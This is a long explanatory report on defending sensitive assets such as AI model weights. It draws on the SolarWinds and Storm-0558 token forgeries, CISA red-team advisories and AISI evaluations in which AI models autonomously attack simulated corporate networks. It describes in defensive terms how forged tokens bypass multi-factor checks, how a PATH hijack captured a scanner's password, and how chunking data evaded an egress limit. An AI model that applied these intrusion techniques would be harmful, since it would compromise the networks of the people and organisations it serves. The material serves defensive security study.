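Google had BeyondCorp in place when Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined the company in 2019, stole secrets about its AI systems. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that runs thousands of chips as one supercomputer.

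During those months Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's designs to build his own AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned within two weeks.

Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first AI-related economic espionage conviction. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

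In its announcement, the Justice Department praised Google's cooperation but did not explain how the copying was discovered. No control stopped it early, since the uploads continued for about eleven months and the files were still in Ding's account eight months later.

Little about Ding's requests would have led the access control engine to deny them. He was a real employee, and the Justice Department says he abused "privileged access" that his job gave him. BeyondCorp can lower a user's trust level for unusual circumstances, such as a new location, but an engineer reading engineering documents at work is not unusual. None of the four checks covers what happens to a document after the engineer opens it. The upload may also have been inconspicuous, because it went to another Google service.

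Ding was an insider, not a state intruder, but requests from the two can look the same at the proxy. A government that recruits an engineer, or secretly controls the engineer's laptop, also sends its requests from an approved device under an authorized user's name. Narrower permissions would reduce what can be stolen this way, but they would still expose any secrets the engineer needs for the job.

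Ding took two thousand pages over eleven months, about six a day, which is far too little for an egress limit to catch. At a generous 100 kilobytes a page, the total would be 200 megabytes. The two terabytes of weights in the earlier example are ten thousand times larger, so a cap on outgoing data could catch a theft of weights that resembled Ding's in every other respect.

### The Defense Department's deadline

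The US Defense Department adopted a zero trust strategy in 2022. It requires the department's agencies and services to reach a "target level" of 91 capability outcomes by 30 September 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2024). David McKeown, then the department's cybersecurity chief, called this his "number one project".

The Pentagon's five-year schedule is short by Google's standard. Google still had exceptions after twelve years, even though it had designed most of its heavily used applications for web browsers, which made them easy to put behind a proxy. Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025) reported that the Pentagon, with two years to go, was preparing a new strategy and a review of dozens of detailed plans from its organizations. Jeanette Duncan, chief information officer of the department's counterintelligence and security agency, said that not all other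 parts of the department had moved at her agency's pace, according to MeriTalk. The deadline still stood in June 2026, when *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) described an AI tool that the Army had built to speed up its transition.

Randy Resnick, who directs the department's zero trust office, said its aim was to keep an adversary from moving laterally or breaking out of a microsegment. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*, which quoted him, also reported that Thunderdome, the zero trust architecture from the department's information systems agency, passed 152 zero trust exercises in April 2025. The NSA's guidelines list 152 activities, so the exercises may have tested those activities one by one. Passing them would show that each control works as specified, but a red team could still find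 a route between the controls or an exception left open by mistake. There seems to be no detailed public account of a red team attacking one of the department's zero trust networks in 2025 or 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how far an intruder would get.

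## Forged sign-ins at SolarWinds customers in 2020 and at Microsoft in 2023

Google's access proxy identifies each user by a token that the company's sign-on system has signed. Many organizations use some version of this arrangement, which fails if an intruder gets the signing key. In 2020 Russian intruders took signing keys from organizations that used SolarWinds software, and in 2023 a Chinese group used one of Microsoft's own keys. Both groups could forge tokens for any user they chose, and the internal boundaries of their victims' networks did little to limit what they could read.

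### A federated sign-in, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical sensor company rents its email from a cloud provider. It doesn't want a second set of passwords there, so it sets up a federated sign-in, in which the mail service relies on the company's identity provider to establish who a user is. The company gives the mail service a public key, a number that can check the company's signatures but cannot produce them. The matching signing key stays with the identity provider. Each sign-in then takes four steps:

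1. The bookkeeper opens the mail site, which holds no password for her and redirects her browser to the company's identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks her password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone. It may also check her laptop.
3. The identity provider writes a token containing her name, the service she wants, an expiry time and a note that she passed the second check. It signs the token and returns it to her browser.
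4. The browser passes the token to the mail service, which checks the signature and the expiry time and opens her mailbox.

The mail service never receives the password or the phone code, and it usually doesn't need to contact the identity provider in the last step. The signature proves that whoever wrote the token had the signing key, but not that anyone signed in.

A thief with the bookkeeper's password still has to get past the phone code. A thief who copies one of her tokens can use it until it expires, often within an hour. But a thief with the signing key can skip the first three steps for any employee until the company replaces the key. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) warned that intruders were already doing this. It explained that a cloud service that accepts a company's tokens is only as secure as the company's machines that sign them. The NSA did not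 attribute the attacks to a flaw in the design of federated sign-in.

### SolarWinds: from a software update to cloud mail

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, entered the network of the software company SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intruders added a backdoor to an update of Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring customers' networks, before the company signed and released it. A customer who checked the signature, as NIST's method recommends, would have found it valid.

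Orion was an excellent place for the intruders to start. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an advisory from the US agency that helps defend civilian government networks, says that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" so that it could see everything it monitored. On a segmented network, a monitoring server is one of the few machines that has good reason to connect to every segment, so the intruders started on a machine that was already allowed across the boundaries.

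The backdoor contacted an outside server in traffic that resembled Orion's own, and the intruders chose which victims to pursue. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* cites SolarWinds' estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received the update. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the campaign compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies, about 0.6 percent of that number. The percentage is rough because CISA also found intrusions that began with guessed passwords or poorly protected administrator accounts. Still, most of the 18,000 seem to have escaped further harm because the intruders were not interested in them, regardless of their defenses.

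At the organizations they pursued, the intruders gained administrator rights over Active Directory, the Microsoft software that runs on domain controllers. With those rights they obtained the token-signing certificate and its signing key. They forged tokens, presented them to cloud services and collected email through the same interfaces that ordinary programs use.

The phone code did not stop the intruders, because the identity provider checks it in the second step of a sign-in, which a forger skips. The mail service only reads a note saying that the check took place, and the forger can write that note too. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) warns that a forged token may bypass multi-factor checks. Access rules fail for a similar reason. If only the finance group may open the payroll files, the intruder writes a token for someone in finance. A service can still apply rules of its own,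 such as refusing logins from abroad, but these intruders often connected through rented servers in the victim's country.

Forged tokens can leave signs. CISA suggests looking for tokens that a cloud service accepted but the identity provider has no record of issuing, which requires collecting and matching logs from both. CISA also suggests looking for accounts that do things outside their owner's job, such as a personnel officer's account opening a database of cyber threats. An intruder who reads only the impersonated person's mail would not stand out in that way.

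### How FireEye noticed, and what eviction required

CISA dates the activity to at least March 2020, and the first public warnings came that December. FireEye, a US security company that was itself a victim, was the first to raise the alarm. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate the intruders had been in its network for several months. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quoted him as saying that they were active for about three hours one day, then absent for a week. On most days there was little unusual traffic to notice.

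In late November 2020, FireEye investigated an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People do this whenever they buy a new phone, and the alert had the lowest severity. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, the company asked the employee, who had not registered the phone. More than 100 FireEye staff then worked on the investigation that uncovered the tampered Orion update.

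The intruders registered the phone because they were logging in to FireEye's network as an employee would and had to pass its second authentication check. They would not have needed a new phone to use a forged token at a service that accepted it. FireEye's discovery is therefore good evidence for following up small anomalies, but weaker evidence that defenders would notice the forgery itself. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, was troubled that no one, including the government with its multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort, had detected the campaign before FireEye.

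Replacing the stolen signing key would not necessarily have removed the intruders. At some organizations, they had added their own credentials to existing cloud applications. Microsoft also reported that they had added new trust relationships, which could let the cloud accept sign-ins made outside the victim's known systems. CISA advised organizations with signs of token abuse to treat the "entire identity trust store" as compromised and rebuild it, and said that rebuilding the whole environment was often safest. Because the intruders had targeted the mail of IT and incident-response staff, defenders had to plan the rebuild over another channel.

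### Microsoft's old consumer key

At the SolarWinds customers, each stolen signing key opened one organization's accounts. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had a signing key belonging to Microsoft, the cloud provider. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to investigate major incidents, interviewed 20 organizations, and Microsoft cooperated.

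Microsoft ran one identity system for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and another, Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID), for businesses and governments. Each had its own signing keys, so a stolen consumer key should have opened only consumer mail. The business system replaced, or rotated, its keys automatically, while staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had planned to retire a 2016 key in March 2021 but left it active, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active.

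A separate mistake allowed a key from one system to work in the other. At customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single place where their applications could look up the valid keys of both systems. It did not adequately update the software that applications used to check tokens, so some applications, including business email, accepted a token without checking which system its key belonged to. According to the Board, the 2016 key then gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, anywhere in the world.

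Storm-0558 used this access on 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the State and Commerce Departments, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft believes that the group chose few targets to lower its risk of discovery. As with SolarWinds, the damage was far smaller than the access allowed because of the intruders' own priorities.

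### The State Department's log rule

The State Department noticed something odd in its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day an analyst saw several alerts from a rule the department had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule compared a log of every program that opened a mailbox with normal use. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but the department investigated and called Microsoft that day.

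The rule worked because it examined what happened to the mail after the sign-in. The forged tokens passed every identity check, but the intruders still had to open the messages. CISA imitated their method in a test and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in this log. For a company with model weights, the equivalent would be a record of every program that reads the weight files, kept on a machine that does not rely on the same identity provider.

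Few customers had the log, because Microsoft sold it as part of a premium license, and even fewer analyzed it closely. Commerce, which had no such license, learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Later records showed that the intruders had been reading its mail since 6 June. Microsoft could turn on the extra logging for Commerce after the discovery but had no past entries to provide.

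By the usual standards, the State Department noticed the intrusion quickly. It told the FBI that the intruders had accessed its mailboxes from 13 June, two days before it noticed. However, two days is slightly longer than the 44 hours needed to copy two terabytes of model weights in the earlier example. The intruders also kept their access after they were discovered. Microsoft first assumed that they had stolen passwords or taken over devices. On its advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads, in case the intruders were stealing tokens from them. Microsoft revoked the key in the last week of June, more than a week after the State Department's first warning. Defenders could then treat any attempt to sign something with the key as evidence of the intruders, since nobody had a legitimate reason to use it.

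### A theft that Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had not confirmed any of them.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis about how Storm-0558 got the key involved an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a maker of mobile network software, and gave one of its engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. The group used the device to enter Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, where it looked for documents about identity systems. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that a crashed signing system had probably left the key in a diagnostic file, which staff then moved to a part of the network that the engineer's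 account could reach. Microsoft soon realized that it had never found such a file containing the key. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The unexplained theft worried the Board because a company that does not know how a key was stolen cannot be sure that it has closed the route, or that the thief took only one key. The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years.

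Microsoft could revoke the key once it understood what was happening, but it could not recover the 60,000 stolen emails. A company could not recover stolen model weights either.

### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

In *One Token to rule them all*, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema (2025) described a flaw that could have given an outsider control of almost any organization's tenant, its separate area in Entra ID, without stealing a key. The flaw involved "actor tokens", which Microsoft's own programs used to contact one another on a user's behalf. An old interface to the directory did not check which tenant an actor token came from, so Mollema could use one from his own test tenant to act as an administrator in another. He tried this only in tenants he had permission to use.

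Issuing one of these tokens created no log entry, nobody could revoke it during the 24 hours it was valid, and customers' access rules did not apply to it. Many tenants contain guest accounts from other organizations, and Mollema thought an attacker could have followed these links and, within minutes, collected the information needed to enter most of the world's tenants. He reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later, and he published his account on 17 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the entry in the public catalog of software flaws, gives it a severity score of 10, the maximum.

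No intruder is known to have used the flaw. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, but customers can do little to confirm this, because reading a tenant's directory through the old interface left no log in the tenant. Changes to a tenant usually left a log entry, but under a real administrator's name.

The mistake resembles the one from 2023. In both cases Microsoft had divided its customers into separate domains, and a service accepted a token from the wrong one. Practical 365's *Death by Token* (2025) pointed out that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security program Microsoft announced in November 2023. A large provider can therefore repeat this kind of error even while paying close attention to security, though one such flaw does not show that the program failed.

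### One identity provider, one blast radius

A segment boundary normally has a few openings so that people can do their jobs, and the systems at those openings must verify each user's identity. If they all rely on one identity provider, anyone who can forge its tokens can get through every opening, however many firewalls separate the segments.

The same applies to rules that require several people, such as the two-administrator rule for the inference service's key store. Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance each year of taking over each administrator's login, independently, and a 1 percent chance of stealing the signing key of the identity provider that handles both approvals. The chance of taking over both logins is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But an intruder with the signing key can forge both approvals, so the total chance is about 1.25 percent. Adding a third approver cuts the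 chance of taking over all the logins to about 0.01 percent but leaves the total at about 1.01 percent. The company would do better to have each administrator sign approvals with a personal hardware key that the key store checks directly.

Some boundaries hold against forged tokens. An intruder with a perfect token still has to connect to the service that accepts it. This protects a file server with no route to the outside, but not cloud mail, which is reachable from the internet. Google's device check also gives partial protection, because the key that signs tokens does not produce device certificates.

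Giving every system its own passwords would avoid the shared signing key, but people would again reuse passwords, and a company would have to find and close dozens of accounts when an employee leaves. A central identity provider lets the company close them all at once. Choosing which few systems to keep out of central sign-in is difficult.

### Remedies and their costs

A hardware security module stores a signing key and produces signatures on request but is built never to release the key. If Microsoft had created and kept the 2016 key in such a module, an ordinary diagnostic file could not have contained it. The modules cost money and limit how many signatures a service can produce, and the Board accepted that they may be unworkable at some scales. A module also signs whatever its server sends, so an intruder who controls that server can get forged tokens signed, but only while that control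 lasts, and the company can log each request.

Shorter key lifetimes limit how long a stolen key works. The Board suggested automatic rotation, for example every month. Such a rule would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023. But every service has to accept the new key before the old one stops working, or users cannot log in, and Microsoft's outage shows how badly this can go. Rotation also leaves at least two weaknesses. An intruder who remains in the signing system can steal each new key, and even a single stolen key could work for up to a month, which is ample time to copy a set of model weights.

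Google took another approach after Operation Aurora, which industry researchers link to Storm-0558. It rebuilt its identity system to record each token it issues in a database, wherever possible, and to check for that record when someone presents a token. A forged token then fails even if its signature is valid. This requires a lookup at each check and a database that stays available. The Board notes that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's tokens. It also cannot stop an intruder who gets the real system to issue a token, because that token will be on record.

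Providers can also limit the access that one key gives. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer's users their own keys and derives tightly limited signing keys from them, so the loss of one key does not expose every other customer. This design would have greatly reduced the damage in 2023. It would do less to protect one company's secret from an intruder already inside that company's account.

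Organizations can give administrators a second account that exists only in the cloud and does not depend on tokens from the office network. This guards against the SolarWinds route, in which intruders used control of an office network to take control of cloud services. CISA recommended a version of this for Orion, advising that a copy running on a customer's own premises should hold no cloud accounts. With separate accounts, administrators have to manage two logins, preferably on two computers, and may be tempted to reuse a password or check email on the wrong machine. Intruders could still use forged tokens from the office network to read ordinary users' mail. Separate accounts would not have helped in 2023 either, because the stolen key belonged to the provider that both kinds of account relied on.

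The most thorough remedy is to give the most sensitive machines a separate identity provider, with its own accounts, signing key and administrators. This small enclave refuses all tokens from the company's main provider. A government red team later failed to enter one such protected part of a federal agency because it lacked the credentials. Mollema's findings also give some support for separation. Microsoft runs separate clouds for certain governments, with their own signing keys, and he thought his attack probably could not have crossed into them from the public cloud. He had no access to test this, and he suspected the attack would have worked between customers within one of those clouds.

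Separate keys were not enough in 2023, because the software that checked tokens accepted either system's keys. An enclave therefore needs its own list of acceptable keys, and someone should regularly test that it rejects valid tokens from the main provider. The company also has to run a second identity system around the clock, keep staff who can restore it in an emergency, and close accounts in both systems. The extra work is reasonable for thirty people who handle model weights, but probably not for thirty thousand employees.

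The inference servers complicate the separation because customers need to reach them. The company could limit customers' tokens to sending questions to the model, and accept only the enclave's own identities for access to the weight files. An intruder with a forged customer token could then question the model but not copy its weights. An intruder who took over the inference program could still read the weights without a token. The two networks may also share more than the company intends. For example, if both install the same monitoring product, a tampered update like Orion's will reach both.

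## A government red team inside a US federal agency

Separate accounts delayed a US government red team inside a large federal agency in 2023, at least for a while. CISA has legal authority to search civilian agencies' networks for weaknesses, with or without notice. In its SILENTSHIELD assessments, a red team imitates a state intruder for months and measures how long it can stay. CISA described the 2023 assessment in advisory AA24-193A, published in July 2024. The red team recorded how it got in and what it reached, whereas Microsoft never learned how Storm-0558 got its key.

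### Five months in secret, three in the open

The assessment lasted about eight months. For the first five, the agency's security staff did not know about it, although a few "trusted agents" at the agency did. The team deleted no system logs, so defenders could later trace the whole intrusion. Otherwise it behaved like a real intruder, disguising its programs as legitimate software and changing the dates on its files. After reaching its first objectives, it switched to a wider range of tools, including those of less skilled attackers, to see whether anyone would react.

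The security operations center, which is responsible for detecting intrusions, did not appear to be investigating. After five months the red team announced itself and spent the remaining three months working with the defenders. It did not tell them which machines and files it had used, so they had to find these themselves. A real intruder would have had no reason to stop after five months, which is already longer than the 122-day median that Kutscher reported for espionage.

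### The Solaris enclave

Part of the agency's network ran on Solaris, an operating system for servers. The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw, but the agency still took more than two weeks to install the patch. It also did not thoroughly examine the affected servers. According to CISA, doing so would have revealed the break-in.

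On the first server, the team found old backup files that any user could read. One contained a hash (a scrambled form) of the password for a privileged account that nobody had used for a long time. The password was weak enough for the team to recover it with a common word list. Most Solaris servers had the same local accounts, so the password gave the team access to much of the enclave.

Some of those servers, including high-value assets, had no internet access, so the team reached them by relaying its traffic through servers that did. An intruder who controlled a neighboring machine with internet access could reach the sensor company's file server in the same way, even though the file server has no internet access itself.

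The old account's password had been changed on a few servers, so the team could not take full control of them. But a security scanner periodically logged in to every server to look for vulnerabilities, and its script called a standard program by a short name instead of its full path. The team put its own program where the server would look first and captured the scanner's password, which gave the team unrestricted control of the whole enclave. Like Orion at SolarWinds' customers, the scanner needed access to everything.

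The team could not cross from Solaris to the agency's main Windows network because the two used separate accounts and it had no Windows credentials. Segmentation offered little protection, since CISA found that internal servers could connect to almost any other machine. Once the team obtained Windows passwords by another route, it showed that it could cross undetected. CISA thinks a patient intruder could probably have obtained Windows credentials anyway, by trying common passwords on many accounts or by using credentials that had already leaked elsewhere.

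### The Windows domain

While the team looked for a way across, it collected employees' names from public sources, worked out their email addresses and wrote to several who regularly dealt with the public. One recipient ran the malicious program. From that person's workstation, the team copied hundreds of megabytes of directory data about the agency's users and computers. Any employee's account could read this data.

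The red team also searched the file servers and found a file that a former employee had left on an open share for IT administrators. The file contained passwords for several service accounts, which programs use to log in. One account had administrator rights over the parent domain, and another had them over most servers in the agency's own domain. Nobody had changed either password in more than eight years.

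The team used these accounts to take over two management servers, one for monitoring other machines and one for configuring them. It stole a server administrator's credentials on the configuration server and used them to get into a jump host, a machine that administrators log in to before reaching more sensitive ones. The agency had given some kinds of administrator separate jump hosts, but server administrators and domain administrators occasionally shared one. When a domain administrator logged in to the shared host, the team stole the session token and used it to reach a domain controller, where it copied the credentials for the entire domain.

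The agency's domain also had trust relationships with other federal organizations, in which each side accepted some of the other's accounts. At the first partner, the team cracked the weak password of a service account, but the account had too few privileges to be much use. That partner trusted a second one, where the team cracked the password of a powerful administrative account and took over a machine. One phishing email had led to the compromise of an organization two steps from the agency. CISA notes that audits rarely examine such paths, partly because no single organization owns the whole route.

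### What slowed the team and what was missing

The agency's identity management product made the team's work harder. Windows keeps password hashes and login tickets in memory, and an intruder who steals one can often use it in place of the password. The product blocked both methods, but the team found ways around it. Some accounts, including the two from the forgotten file, were not enrolled in the product, so their plain passwords still worked. The team could also take over the sessions of people who were already logged in. According to CISA, the defenders did not know the product well, had not tested it exhaustively against such techniques and did not monitor its alerts.

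After taking control of the domain, the red team confirmed that it could reach several high-value assets and the "tier zero" systems that control everyone else's access. None of these machines had any noticeable additional protection. CISA recommends that such machines accept administrator logins only from designated accounts and workstations. This would also make intruders easier to detect, because few people would have a reason to connect.

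For an owner of model weights, this is probably the most useful finding in the advisory. The agency had an identity product, role-based jump hosts and detection software, but it had applied them across a large network and left gaps in each. Keeping a strict boundary around twenty machines is more manageable than closing every gap in an agency, although the administrators who maintain the boundary still need watching.

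### Eight gigabytes in an afternoon

A fault in one of the team's implants sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic across the network in one afternoon. CISA reports that the agency's tools did not classify the traffic as anomalous. If the afternoon lasted five hours, the rate was 1.6 gigabytes an hour. An intruder who sustained that rate day and night could move the two terabytes of weights from the earlier example in about 52 days, roughly a third of the time the team spent undetected.

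Anomaly detection requires judging whether traffic is suspicious, and here that judgment failed. The connection used ordinary web protocols and came from a workstation where someone might well have been browsing. A hard cap of one gigabyte a day on that workstation would have cut off the transfer in less than 40 minutes without requiring any such judgment, though a cap that low might also have annoyed the user.

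People at the agency had noticed other parts of the intrusion. Detection software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the original phishing program, but staff did not always review the alerts. Solaris administrators spent weeks investigating strange traffic without telling the security operations center. The team watched them search for its files, then reinstalled its program under a new name and connected it to a new outside server. The forensic staff wrote a report on the first Solaris break-in but did not establish how far the intruders had spread.

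The agency did most of its threat hunting and incident response in a separate domain, in line with assume-breach design. But its staff discussed active investigations through accounts in the compromised domain. The red team also identified a likely route into the separate domain through the identity management server, which it had already compromised. This was another case where a shared identity system could have let an intruder cross between segments, as stolen signing keys had done elsewhere.

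During the three months of cooperation, the defenders became faster and learned to search for suspicious behavior as well as known malware. They later removed more than 30 percent of their Windows service accounts and rebuilt whole clusters of servers. These repairs are sensible, but CISA does not report testing them with a second surprise attack.

### A critical infrastructure operator that fought back

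Defenders did better in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A, November 2024), which covers an assessment of about three months at a critical infrastructure organization that had requested it. The team first sent phishing emails to 13 people, one of whom ran two malicious programs. A security product that the team did not know about blocked both programs and raised an alert that nobody read.

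The team then found a web shell (a hidden page for running commands on a server), probably left by a participant in an earlier security test. It used the shell to get in and reported both the shell and the flaw behind it to the organization. From there it reached a shared drive with the personal files of hundreds of users and collected 61 private login keys. Two belonged to accounts with full control of hundreds of Linux servers. About two weeks after entering, the team took over a Windows domain controller.

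This organization responded to the warning by searching for intruders. Its defenders declared an incident within about a week, and over several weeks they cut the team back to four machines. They analyzed records of connections between machines, and also noticed someone using a powerful key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. CISA reports that the team lost considerable time rebuilding its access and was late reaching many sensitive systems, though it still got into some of them. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would watch and report without blocking, so we can't infer much from the team's later progress about how well they could have stopped it.

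The defenders missed nearly everything the red team did in the Windows environment, including stealing the domain's credentials. CISA writes that its teams gain access to Active Directory in most engagements and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively.

Two preventive measures worked throughout the attack. The team tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts and failed on all of them, whereas weak service passwords had helped it at the federal agency and both partners. It also never found a path to the internal network of the devices that run the physical equipment. It reached a database that those devices feed, and it used login details from a user's files to reach a dashboard for monitoring the equipment. The team was running out of time by then, so a longer attack might have gone further, but its failure to reach the device network is still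 the best evidence for segmentation in either assessment.

The team also tested whether it could steal data by sending one gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine. A web proxy probably blocked the first attempt. The team then split the data into 100-megabyte blocks, and the second attempt succeeded. The defenders blocked the outside address and removed the team from the machine it had used, but only hours after the data had left. An attacker can easily evade a limit on each transfer by splitting the data, so an egress limit has to count the total sent across transfers.

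### How far two assessments can be generalized

The two assessments do not establish that active hunting explains the difference between the organizations. Both organizations received a warning about the team's way in and only the second followed it up properly, but they also differed in their equipment, staff and passwords, and one had asked for the test. Neither assessment had a control group, such as a similar network without the defense in question. A real intruder also would not warn the victim.

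CISA presumably published these cases because they were instructive. An assessment in which the team got nowhere would make a shorter advisory, and organizations might object to publishing a very embarrassing one. Two accounts cannot provide a success rate for assume-breach defenses, but they show that particular routes existed and that particular barriers, such as strong service passwords, stopped professionals trying to get past them.

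### AI attackers on a simulated network

A simulation avoids some of these problems because researchers can attack the same network repeatedly under the same conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones" to test how well AI models can carry out an attack on their own. It has about 20 machines in four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. Along the way, the model has to map the network, steal credentials and move laterally, much as CISA's teams did.

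In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. AISI reported that it finished in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs.

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. The results therefore show how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses that AISI placed there, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

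AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators and protective software on its machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The attacker had to obtain the password hash of the research domain's main administrator. Two OpenAI models did so in every run that was not cut short, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

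| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

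The samples are small. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 percent, and that range applies only to this network.

Zero Energy was also an accidental assume-breach test. A misconfigured router let the models contact internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The network lacked the clutter that builds up over years and can hide a forgotten password file, so the models had to develop their own attacks. Cleaning up a network may therefore not be enough to protect it from such an attacker.

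Several conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

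### Detection against a faster attacker

The infrastructure operator took about a week to declare an incident, which was tolerable against people who needed two weeks to reach a domain controller. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An attack that fast could start at six in the evening and finish before midnight. The comparison is rough because real networks are larger than Zero Energy, but an alert that waits for the morning shift could easily be too late.

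Low cost also allows more attempts. At the median price of $168, a hundred runs would cost less than $17,000. If defenders stop nine attacks in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance should be lower against a single target, because its defenders would learn from the early attempts, but not necessarily for an attacker who tries ten different organizations.

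Outside the laboratory, the NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers have used known flaws and common tools, but they can now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply.

Defenders could automate their response too, but a mistaken response can also do damage. At the infrastructure operator, fully removing the red team would have meant shutting down a server that hundreds of systems depended on. Few managers would let a program make that decision unsupervised. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that, for this reason, automated defense may struggle to keep up with automated attack. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* gives a more optimistic view, reporting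 that AI attackers' success rates fell to between 0 and 55 percent once an automated defender could close ports and change rules. But Alias Robotics sells such systems, and its test network was simulated, so closing a port disrupted no real services.

An AI attacker can find credentials and move between machines faster, but it can't shorten the time needed to copy a large file over a given line, which was 44 hours in the earlier example. If the attacker takes over the network in 15.4 hours instead of two weeks, the whole theft takes about two and a half days instead of sixteen. Copying then accounts for three-quarters of the time, and the owner can make it take longer by limiting how fast data may leave.

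## Volt Typhoon and the search for dormant intruders

The AI models in AISI's simulations tried to reach their target as fast as they could. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese government, instead gets into a network, collects passwords and then does very little, sometimes for years. Such an intruder may not set off an alarm for a long time, so defenders have to search for it.

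### What the group seems to want

*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates Volt Typhoon's first intrusions, on Guam and the US mainland, to mid-2021. The US and four allies described the group in a joint advisory on 24 May 2023, and Microsoft published a technical report the same day. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

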